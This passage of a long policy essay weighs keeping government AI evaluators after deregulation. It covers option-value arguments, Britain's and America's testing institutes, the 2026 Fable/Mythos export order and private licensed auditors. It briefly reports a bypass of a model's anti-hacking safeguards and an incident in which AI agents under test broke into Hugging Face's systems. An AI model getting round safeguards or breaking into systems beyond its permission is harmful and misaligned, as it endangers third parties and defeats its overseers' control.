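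People who agree that the state should keep this capacity can still disagree about who should hold it. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the civilian institute to evaluate models, while a White House order from the same week put the National Security Agency in charge.

These supporters are less independent of one another than they may seem. Ball has since left the foundation to build a policy team at OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Clark, who agrees with all of Winter and Bullock's recommendations but doubts that mild powers stay mild, works for one of OpenAI's main rivals. An AI company has an obvious reason to prefer a testing body that can't block releases over a licensing agency that can. Its support is good evidence that the industry could accept such a body,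 but weaker evidence that the body would protect the public.

### Option value

Economists use the term "option value" for what it is worth to be able to decide later, with better information. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea for decisions about developing land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version with two periods. Development is permanent, and the value of preserving the land becomes known only at the start of the second period. Only a government that has waited until then can use that information to decide whether to develop the land.

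The OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses a forest as its example. If the government preserves the forest for now and it turns out to be valuable, continued preservation is worth 320 in total and clearing it for farms is worth 140. If the forest turns out to be ordinary, preservation is worth only 60 and clearing is still worth 140. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely. A government that has to fix its later policy in advance does best to preserve the forest, for an average of 190. One that can look first will preserve a valuable forest and clear an ordinary one, for an average of 230. The difference of 40 is the option value. In general form:

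option value = E[max(K, C)] − max(E[K], E[C])

Here K is the later value of keeping the forest, C is the later value of clearing it, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The result is never negative, because a government that gets information before deciding can always ignore it.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the same idea for business investment. When a firm builds a factory at a cost it can't recover, it gives up the chance to see where prices go first, and it should count that loss as part of the cost of building. Fisher showed that the land model and the factory model are formally equivalent, although the OECD cites later work by Traeger that treats the two option values as distinct but related. In Fisher's account, waiting has value only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime, and the information has value only if they can still act on it.

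A government that puts off regulating AI can't assume it will learn more by waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that in Arrow and Fisher's model information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. But a government learns about an AI model's dangerous abilities only if somebody runs tests or sends in reports. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of businesses adopting AI, distinguishes firms that simply wait, which stay flexible but build no capability of their own, from firms that run a small pilot, which pay to learn before they commit. A government that repeals its rules but keeps its evaluators is like the firm that runs a pilot, while one that also dismisses its evaluators is like the firm that simply waits.

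Irreversibility can also be a reason to act early. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, weighs two kinds. Firms cannot recover the money they spend complying with a policy, which favours waiting, but some of the environmental damage caused by delay is also permanent, which favours acting now. In his numerical example, a policy to stop a pollutant costs $2 billion, and adopting it at once would bring a net gain of $0.5 billion by an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Waiting ten years to learn how harmful the pollutant is would be better by a further $87 million. If the pollutant breaks down half as fast, however, immediate adoption is better than waiting by $162 million.

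Pindyck also finds that greater uncertainty strengthens the case for waiting. When he widens the range of possible future harm without changing its average, the gain from waiting rises from $87 million to $506 million. This supports Winter and Bullock's argument that deep uncertainty is a reason to delay, provided the government learns what it needs to know. They write more about the difficulty of undoing rules than about the difficulty of undoing harm. Once a developer has published a model's weights, for example, nobody can recall every copy.

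### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and has two periods. A danger from AI appears in the second period with probability p = 0.2. Rules cost society 10 in each period they are in force. If the danger appears, it does harm of 100 without rules and 20 with them. Keeping enough capacity to detect the danger and respond costs 1.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
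| Regulate now and keep the rules | 10 + 10 + 0.2 × 20 | 24 |
| Wait with capacity, and regulate only if the danger appears | 1 + 0.2 × (10 + 20) | 7 |
| Wait without capacity | 0.2 × 100 | 20 |

Regulating now is expensive because society pays for the rules even though, four times out of five, the danger never comes. Waiting without capacity saves that money but leaves the country exposed to the full harm. Neither form of waiting imposes any rules in the first period, yet waiting without capacity costs almost three times as much as waiting with it.

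The ranking stays the same even if some of the numbers change a lot. Keeping capacity is the better choice until its cost reaches almost 14. At a cost of 1, it is worth keeping whenever the chance of danger is above about 1.4%. The example therefore supports Winter and Bullock's relaxed attitude to public spending, and Bullock's claim that a small chance of transformative AI is enough.

The expected cost of 20 applies if a government without capacity does nothing. It might instead impose the rules in the second period without knowing whether they were needed, at an expected cost of 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14. Compared with that, checking first whether the rules are needed saves 8, before subtracting the cost of capacity. This saving is the option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense. An unprepared government might also respond to the danger with rules that cost 10 and prevent nothing, which would make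 its expected cost 22, worse than doing nothing.

So far the example has assumed that a government with capacity always acts on a warning. Suppose it does so only with probability a. When it fails to act, the country suffers the full harm of 100, so waiting with capacity costs

1 + 0.2 × [30a + 100(1 − a)] = 21 − 14a.

The cost is 7 if the government always acts (a = 1) and 14 if it acts half the time (a = 0.5). If it never acts, the cost is 21, and the country would have been better off not paying for evaluators. A low a also strengthens the case for regulating early. When a is 1, waiting with capacity costs less than regulating now, however likely the danger is. When a is 0.5, regulating now costs less once the probability of danger, p, is above about 0.42.

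A government that has let its capacity go may be able to rebuild it. Suppose that with probability r it rebuilds in time, at no cost, and then acts. The expected loss from waiting without capacity is then 20 − 14r. If a government that keeps its capacity always acts on warnings, keeping it is worthwhile only when r is below about 0.93. A government would therefore need to be very confident of rebuilding in time before it let its evaluators go to save money. If it would act on only half of all warnings, whether from an old team or a rebuilt one, the threshold falls to about 0.86.

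The example leaves out dangers that appear in the first period, which would strengthen the case for early rules. It also leaves out the possibility that having the capacity to regulate leads to unnecessary regulation, which would weaken the case for keeping that capacity. Adding either would change the totals, but the answer would still depend heavily on a and r.

### Two questions of fact

Winter and Bullock's claim about lead times is, in effect, that r is low. They give less attention to a, but some of their own evidence suggests that it may be low as well. If Congress passes so few laws that it would probably never replace a ban on state rules, it may also fail to act when federal evaluators report a danger. Egan and colleagues estimate that a regulation typically takes two to three years to write, which also suggests that a may be low.

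Some of Winter and Bullock's measures would raise *a*. An if-then commitment lets legislators agree on a response before an emergency, so the government can act on a warning without waiting for a new law. Agencies that can update their own definitions can also move faster than Congress. But Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out any large expansion of emergency powers such as those in the Defense Production Act, because a government could turn those powers against its opponents. That choice may well be right, but emergency powers are among the quickest ways to act on a warning.

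Both a and r are matters of fact, though nobody can measure them exactly in advance. Evidence about a would include how often officials have acted on technical warnings and whether the people who receive an evaluator's report have the legal power to act on it. Evidence about r would include how long other agencies have taken to replace lost experts and how much warning officials are likely to get of a dangerous model. Two people can agree that deregulation with capacity differs from deregulation without it and still disagree about whether to keep the evaluators, because one expects a new team to take six months to assemble and the other expects six years.

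## The case that expertise without legal power is not oversight

In the worked example, a government that never acts on its evaluators' warnings is slightly worse off than one that never hired any evaluators. Some critics of AI testing bodies think Britain and the United States are close to that position. They take oversight to mean the ability to change what a developer does, so they think a government that can only watch has already lost it.

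*Safety first?* (2024), an essay from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, argues this by comparing AI with medicines. Drug companies may help design the standards for clinical trials, but the regulator decides whether a drug goes on sale. Britain's AI testing carries no such power, and the essay likens it to testing drugs against standards that the manufacturer alone has chosen. It concludes that testing is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute".

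Fukuyama, who made a case for an AI regulator in 2026, had long counted the enforcement of laws as part of a state's strength. By that definition, a state with excellent AI laboratories but no means of enforcement is weak in this field. But the definition doesn't settle whether expertise without legal power is oversight, because a government that has repealed its AI rules has no such rules to enforce.

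### Access by agreement

Before the 2023 AI safety summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to let the British institute test their newest models before release. *Safety first?* reports that by May 2024, three of the four developers had failed to give the institute the access it requested for their latest models. The institute had no legal remedy.

Even when a company cooperated, testers usually had only black-box access and could not see the model's training data. A company could also let them examine one version and then sell another, a risk the Ada Lovelace Institute calls "bait-and-switch".

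Access has improved since then, as the US institute's record shows, but companies still grant it by choice.

The British government has shown little interest in giving its AI Security Institute legal powers. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that Baroness Lloyd of Effra, asked whether ministers planned to give the institute binding regulatory functions, answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. A health regulator can then act on a hospital's diagnostic tool, but it is less clear who would act on a general-purpose model before anyone has put it to a particular use.

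The Ada Lovelace Institute returned to the subject in July 2026. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the institute credited the British testers with world-class technical capacity but found that they still relied on voluntary cooperation and were disconnected from regulatory action. The institute now wants a dedicated regulator that can compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when harm appears. So the critics accept that Britain has the capacity but deny that this amounts to oversight.

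### Findings that nobody has to act on

Test results have no effect unless somebody acts on them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts from AI developers, testing companies, universities and civil society. Interviewees described cases in which a company had responded well, most often OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-4 for further testing and new safeguards. But the report concluded that results pointing to significant risks rarely slowed a model's development or release by much, and almost never stopped it.

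The interviews suggest some reasons. One expert said that certain companies avoided evaluations so that nobody could later hold them accountable for known flaws. Another said that many companies ran tests without first deciding what result would be unacceptable, so executives had to judge the results subjectively afterwards, while also considering a launch.

The study contrasts this with the Federal Trade Commission's treatment of Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used a racially biased facial recognition system. The commission made Rite Aid delete the system and its data, and banned the company from using facial recognition for five years. The Ada Lovelace Institute uses this contrast to argue for external evaluators with the power to compel remedies.

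The interviews date from early 2024 and mostly concern tests run by companies themselves or by private contractors. A government's finding is harder to ignore, if only because that government may be a customer. But a developer that dislikes the finding can still legally release the model.

### Depending on the companies under test

An evaluator who needs a company's permission to work has a reason to stay on good terms with it. In *Under the radar?*, one expert feared that developers would pick the outside evaluators most likely to give favourable results, and another feared that developers would control what those evaluators published. A government body is under less pressure than a contractor because the company doesn't pay it, but it too may want the company to give it access again.

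When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, it announced a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, welcomed signs that the testers might examine the dangers of military AI. But she warned against superficial checks that would give systems "a clean chit before they are ready", and wanted evaluation kept separate from industry partnerships. The government had told the UK Parliament that the institute's work was rooted in those partnerships, which it presented as an advantage.

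In the statement, Khlaaf warns about incentives but does not accuse the institute of softening a finding. Softening would be hard to detect from outside, because readers of a mild report rarely know what was in an earlier draft.

The dependence extends to staff. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, many people consider the US institute's technical talent among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Such experience helps testers know where to look, but it also means they belong to the same small profession as the people they test. A statute can force a company to give the regulator access to its models, but the regulator would still recruit from the companies it regulates.

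### The order against Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the US government used legal power to restrict a frontier model for the first time, and its own evaluators seem to have had little to do with the decision.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations to help defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards to keep people from exploiting its hacking skills. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the British institute, private testers and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the launch.

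Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way round them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what followed. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. Soon after five that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. The company could not check its users' nationality, and by ten o'clock it had switched both models off for everyone.

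The flaw may not have been the only reason for the order. The administration had approved 111 organisations to use an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had also quarrelled with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Ten days after the order, OpenAI updated a cybersecurity model that rivalled Mythos and met much less resistance. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) therefore asked what had really prompted the action against Anthropic.

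The letter's legal basis was new. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies two grounds in it: a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that neither ground fits easily because the models' weights stay on servers in the United States and foreign users can only use the models' capabilities. Bullock, co-author of *Radical Optionality*, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

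The technical basis was also disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities that Fable had found in Amazon's tests. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they didn't already have. These are the company's own results, but it is a government testing team's job to check such claims.

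The US institute is part of the department that issued the order. Transformer reports that the institute seems to have tested the model days earlier and that its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. Neither the testing nor the briefing appears to have affected the outcome much. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among cabinet members, advisers and business leaders whom the president listened to. *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026) reports that the following week Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models at the G7 summit.

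After the order took effect, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. The institute's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers already thought so on 12 June, officials could have asked them and learned of a reason to hesitate.

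Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks itself, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic also offered government evaluators its engineers, computing power and testing tools. These will help an institute with little money, but they will also make it more dependent on a company it tests.

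### The delay of GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. The government issued no order. An unnamed source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it. This was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release.

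OpenAI agreed, and about 20 organisations got the model, according to Stan's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (2026). But OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*.

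The US institute then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the public release, which followed two days later (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official pointed to an executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory federal licensing of AI models and makes government testing voluntary.

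Formally, then, OpenAI could have refused. It may not have felt free to, since two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had in effect shut down its main rival's best models. But a source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the shutdown. Transformer describes the institute as peripheral to this decision too, while Axios and Stan place its tests just before the go-ahead. Both accounts can be true if the institute did the testing and other people decided. Nobody outside the government can tell whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

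These events support the critics in one respect, since, as Transformer points out, nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the institute. But the United States did have legal power in June 2026, and used it to force a product that Anthropic says had reached hundreds of millions of people off the market in under five hours. No rule tied this power to the government's own experts. In the worked example's terms, the probability of acting on a warning was close to 1 when it came from Amazon's chief executive, and remains unknown for a warning from the government's testers. The critics may be right that expertise without power is not oversight, but the Fable order suggests that legal power also works poorly without expertise.

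### What testers achieve without compulsion

Defenders of voluntary testing reply that a government has to understand AI models before it can write sensible rules about them. The Ada Lovelace Institute partly agrees. Its paper *Under the radar?* ranks possible government uses of evaluations by how workable they are now: gathering evidence for policy first, investigating a particular model or company second, and licensing last. It also advises against basing substantial policy decisions on current evaluations alone.

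This advice fits poorly with the Ada Lovelace Institute's own demand for approval powers. If tests can't yet show whether a model is safe, a regulator that must use them to approve or block models will often make the wrong decision. The institute proposes improving the science behind the tests and testing products in the settings where people use them. That will take years, and a testing body without legal powers could do much of the work.

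Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute goes further. In *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026), published two weeks before the Fable order, he argued that voluntary agreements already gave the government an "early alert system" and an independent check on companies' safety claims. The Fable episode does little to support this, because a company raised the alert that prompted the government to act, and the response largely bypassed the government's institute.

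There is better evidence that developers respond to testers. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after its exchanges with the administration over GPT-5.6, and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Transformer found that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published for their newest models list multiple vulnerabilities found by British testers. A company that publishes such a finding has at least accepted it, and has a commercial reason to fix the flaw. Anthropic's new filter is weaker evidence, because the company built it while its models were under an export order.

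A comparison of the two institutes also counts against the view that legal power is what matters, because neither has it, yet Transformer judges the British one to have more influence across government. The British institute's work feeds into regulatory regimes, it has far more money and staff, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

But this kind of influence is fragile. A new prime minister may want a different adviser. Publication can pressure companies and legislators only while testers are free to publish, and in June the US administration stopped its institute from releasing model assessments.

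### Authority as a fifth element

One way to meet the objection would be to add legal authority to the retained-capacity test as a fifth element. The test already includes the power to gather information. The new element would be the power to change what a developer does, for instance by delaying a release or ordering a fix.

If legal power means approving or refusing every release, the retained-capacity test can no longer tell deregulation from loss of oversight. Any government that repealed an approval rule would fail, whatever else it kept. Britain and the United States would count as never having had oversight of frontier models, so they could not have lost it. Someone who believes that testing models is meaningless without approval powers should therefore reject the retained-capacity test instead of amending it.

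A reserve power is easier to reconcile with deregulation. A legislature could repeal every routine requirement and still let the government stop a release on evidence of a serious danger that the law defines in advance. Anthropic asked for something similar on the day it lost its models, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts". OpenAI's plan of the same month would not supply this fifth element, because it leaves the release decision with the developer.

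The Fable order suggests a further condition, that officials get their own experts' assessment and respond to it before they use the power. This would add no burden on developers. Transformer describes two bills on the institute's role, but mentions no requirement in either that a cabinet secretary consult the institute before ordering a model off the market. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the institute's present role into law. The Great American AI Act, still a draft, would have the institute license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire one, but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

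The wording of a reserve power would matter a lot. Until 12 June 2026, the export-control statute was in effect such a power. It had no trigger written for AI models, and officials used it within about a day of a phone call.

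## The case against relying on government capacity

In June 2026 the White House, without issuing an order, persuaded OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. People who distrust regulators would expect this of a government that gives up its rules but keeps its staff. They think officials who have data, expertise and reserve powers will find ways to use them, so a country that passes the retained-capacity test has only partly deregulated.

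### Regulation in waiting

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, argues in its 2026 essay *Misalignment by design* that public funding, industrial policy, procurement mandates and official guidance are all forms of regulation. It calls them "regulatory dark matter" because they steer companies without necessarily appearing in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. CEI considers political power a more pressing danger than powerful AI and would rely on property rights, liability, competition between states and ordinary law.

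The essay is mainly about infrastructure and public spending, but its reasoning also applies to a testing body. An institute that publishes a voluntary standard can influence every developer that wants to sell to the government.

Adam Thierer's position, as Winter and Bullock describe it, allows for a small expert body, since officials can't encourage voluntary standards well unless some of them understand the technology. CEI's view leaves very little room for such a body, because CEI regards guidance as a form of control.

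The theory behind these fears is public choice economics, which explains what agencies do by the incentives of the officials, lobbyists and politicians around them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, applies it to a central AI regulator. AI companies would know far more than the regulator's staff, who would tend to defer to them even without corruption. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, whose income AI threatens, could also lobby this single office to slow AI down, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's work. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly, and that a technical agency makes it too easy for them to avoid doing so.

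This argument is strongest against an agency that can make binding rules. Lobbyists have less to gain from an office that can only test models and report the results. Ball suggests the director of the US institute as a possible member of the licensing commission he proposes, and he notes that both the US and British institutes had, by most accounts, hired capable people.

But a testing office may later gain regulatory powers. The Great American AI Act, the House draft bill of June 2026, would establish the US institute in law and let it license auditors. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports complaints about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and about data-sharing duties that could expose trade secrets. Each violation could cost a developer $1 million. Congress has not passed the draft, but it proposed giving powers to an institute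 that had none, less than three years after the institute's launch.

American controls on chip exports fit the theory less well. Ball recounts that in October 2022 the Biden administration set out to restrict China's access to a narrow range of products, and within about two years it was trying to regulate large data centres and the use of frontier models around the world. He blames smuggling, which led officials to keep widening the rules. The Commerce Department bureau that enforced them was short of money and ran on outdated computer systems, but its mandate still grew. Officials need few resources to write a sweeping rule, but they need money and staff to apply it with judgement. Underfunding an agency to restrain it may therefore make enforcement worse without narrowing the rules.

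### Would fewer experts mean less interference?

Winter and Bullock concede that giving regulators a "hammer" may tempt them to use it too early. They answer that elected politicians should supervise the regulators, and that most of their proposals, such as evaluations, whistleblower protection and better hiring, leave little room for abuse.

This answer omits the parts of their plan that a deregulator would fear most. They also want agencies to be able to update the definition of a "frontier model", which could let officials extend a law to more companies without a legislative vote. They suggest making compliance with voluntary security standards a condition of federal grants and contracts, which is almost exactly what CEI means by "dark matter".

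They take deliberate abuse of power more seriously. Their example is a dispute between the Department of War (the Pentagon) and Anthropic, which was under way when they wrote in April 2026. They say the government appeared to be using powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. Their plan leaves out wider emergency powers, and they suggest forbidding officials to use AI systems that would carry out illegal orders. But they rely on Congress and the White House to supervise the agencies. The pressure on Anthropic came from the executive branch itself, and by their own account Congress passes few laws.

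Their reply is more convincing about evaluators. The Pentagon did not need an AI testing team to threaten Anthropic, and the Commerce Department seems to have paid little attention to its own team before the Fable order. Dismissing the testers would have left all of the government's coercive powers in place and removed some of the people best able to argue for restraint.

GPT-5.6 is a more awkward case for Winter and Bullock, who think it quite unlikely that a government's skill at evaluating models would contribute to bad outcomes. The model's public release waited on government tests that were officially voluntary, so testing became a means of pressure. Their view looks too confident after June. A statute limiting what officials may ask of a company during a test would address the problem more directly than employing fewer people who can run one.

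Some overreach might also be acceptable. With the invented numbers in the earlier worked example, keeping evaluators is better than dismissing them unless keeping them makes unnecessary rules in both periods more than about 72% likely. The evidence so far shows only that overreach is possible, so the agency's critics still need to show that it is probable to justify shrinking the agency.

### Private regulators with a public licence

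Others who distrust a central regulator still want the expertise, but outside government. In a 2025 Washington Examiner opinion piece, *AI governance at a crossroads*, the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye accused the original US institute of favouring "regulation hawks" and hoped that AI governance would become increasingly private.

The idea of licensed private regulators for AI goes back to Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark's employer, Anthropic, is one of the companies that such regulators would oversee. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, set out the fuller version. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to turn their aims into tests, while industry bodies that have the skill lack a democratic mandate. Their scheme divides the work:

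1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Companies and non-profits apply for a licence to regulate, and must show that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Every developer that the law covers must buy the services of a licensed regulator. It can choose among them and switch.
4. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors the developer and, if the government authorises it, collects fines.
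5. The government audits the results. It can attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it.

Hadfield and Clark apply this to the risk that a frontier model helps someone make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A public group of experts would license companies whose testing gives high confidence that a model does not help terrorists produce certain toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and revise their view as they watched the companies work.

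Ball took much of his inspiration from this paper but made his scheme voluntary. A legislature would set up a commission to license private bodies, and a developer could have one of them certify its safety and security practices and audit it every year. In return, the developer would gain a safe harbour from tort liability, so people harmed by what users did with its models could not sue it for damages. Ball compares this to the telephone system, where people defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company.

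The protection would not cover a reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developer, or harm from a company's own use of its models. It would therefore probably not have covered the July 2026 incident, investigated by METR, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

A private body could end a developer's protection from lawsuits if the developer broke its standards. If the body was negligent, for instance by ignoring violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and every company it had certified would lose protection at once. Ball intends this to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body, since each would suffer for the others' failures. But if most leading developers used the same body, revoking its licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits, and the commission might hesitate even when it had good grounds.

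Ball's practical reasons for preferring private bodies are that agencies adopt new technology slowly and Congress underfunds even bipartisan programmes. Companies may also fear that data they give one regulator will reach another. Private bodies risk conflicts of interest, because many of their experts would come from AI companies and might still own shares in them. Ball suggests making staff sell these shares or capping the proportion of staff with industry experience.

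### Independent verification organisations

American legislators have taken up a version of these ideas in which a government licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to assess AI systems. The approach's main promoter is Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper.

The Great American AI Act would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire licensed auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), Cybersecurity Dive reports. The IVOs would continually assess whether a developer's safety framework reduces catastrophic risks to an acceptable level, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), who co-sponsors the draft. After a bad result, the IVO would notify the US attorney general and those of participating states, who could ask a court to stop the developer or penalise it, according to Fathom's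 *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The sponsors have since introduced the part on audits and transparency as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

The skills an IVO needs depend on what it examines. Cybersecurity Dive describes an audit of whether companies comply with the draft's transparency requirements, while Fathom wants IVOs to test the models themselves and compares this to crash-testing a car. An accountant could do much of a compliance audit, but testing a model takes the same skills as the government institutes' work.

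Fathom also compares the draft with the AI companies' own proposals. The draft and Anthropic's plan would have the US institute decide what level of safety is good enough. OpenAI's plan would have the institute set only the audit methods, and would let developers hire auditors that the government had not licensed. Fathom considers this the weakest version. Fathom itself would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property.

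California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, is entirely voluntary. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until the start of 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing them, and consider grounds such as conflicts of interest, false statements and cybersecurity lapses. A developer may pay the IVO that assesses it, but the payment can't depend on the result. The law gives developers no safe harbour. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

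Other states have gone less far. Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in which, according to Fathom, the state sets safety goals and IVOs work out how to test for them. The Virginia General Assembly asked its technology commission to study the idea and, if the commission favoured it, to consider whether any state agency could run a licensing scheme.

### How small the public supervisor could be

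Winter and Bullock observe that both Ball's plan and the one by Hadfield and Clark depend on a competent, well-funded public office. Hadfield and Clark agree that the government would still need its own technical experts. They cite the credit-rating agencies, which no government body formally oversaw before the 2008 financial crisis, and the underfunded supervision of Boeing's aircraft certification.

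Government supervision matters so much in Hadfield and Clark's market because private regulators compete on cost and efficiency, while the licence is supposed to guarantee quality. Rivals might expose one another's cheating, but if the government can't tell good testing from bad, developers have a strong incentive to buy the cheapest. A government can judge a regulator of self-driving cars by counting crashes, but it can't wait to count biological attacks, so for those it has to judge the tests themselves, which requires people who could run them.

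Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to reduce the government's oversight work somewhat, because it might oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. This benefit largely disappears for frontier developers. Winter and Bullock estimate that there are only about five, so a government that licensed five private bodies to test them would have about as many organisations to oversee as before. With so few customers, the private bodies might also lack enough business to compete, a risk Hadfield and Clark acknowledge.

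A supervisor could still save work by repeating only some of the tests. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and the supervisor repeats five of the 20 evaluations. One team could do that in a year if each evaluation took several weeks, as the British institute allows for a full programme. However few tests it repeated, the supervisor would need specialists in biology, cybersecurity and model behaviour, as well as lawyers and investigators to check the private bodies' records. A credible supervisor for catastrophic risks would probably need at least a few dozen people. It would also need access to the models, incident reports and the power to demand documents. Together with the staff, these are all four elements of the retained-capacity test on a smaller scale.

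California can manage with less government capacity because its supervisor's decisions have smaller consequences. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a new AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but the final law gives the work to an existing agency and appropriates no money. If that agency designates a poor IVO, the designation may mislead customers and perhaps a jury, but it doesn't release any company from a legal duty. A supervisor needs much more capacity if its licences shield companies from lawsuits or replace government testing.

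### What would count as loss of oversight

Under the retained-capacity test, a government that repeals its testing requirement and dismisses all its evaluators has lost oversight. Someone who shares CEI's view would call this deregulation done properly, since the courts and ordinary law remain. They would worry instead about the public losing oversight of its own government when officials steer companies through grants, memos and private requests that no legislature has voted on. By that standard, the GPT-5.6 request was a loss of oversight, even though the government's testers kept working throughout. Ball's safe harbour might be another, because it would remove some of the liability that CEI wants to rely on instead of agencies.

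Supporters of private governance would first ask who had taken over the dismissed evaluators' work. They would see no loss of oversight if licensed private testers had the same access to models and a public supervisor could catch the bad ones. In their view, oversight would be lost wherever the public had to rely on what developers chose to disclose, however many experts the government employed. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece from Fathom in the Washington Examiner, says the country is "flying blind" in this way, although the US institute was already testing frontier models. Their own schemes also imply that oversight is lost if the licensing office can no longer tell a rigorous tester from a lenient one, because developers could then choose the most lenient.

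## Did the US institute keep its capacity after 2025?

President Trump ended the federal reporting requirement for AI developers in January 2025 but left NIST's testing institute in place. The retained-capacity test should be useful in cases like this.

The answer depends on whether one looks at the institute's capacity on paper, meaning its mandate, posts, budget and signed agreements, or its working capacity, meaning its ability to finish a sound evaluation and get the result to someone who will use it.

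### A new name and a longer list of tasks

The institute first came close to losing most of its staff. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, relayed reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The plan targeted employees on probation, which usually covers the first year in a federal job. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation because the institute was so new. Such a cut could have emptied the testing team even if nobody in the administration opposed AI testing.

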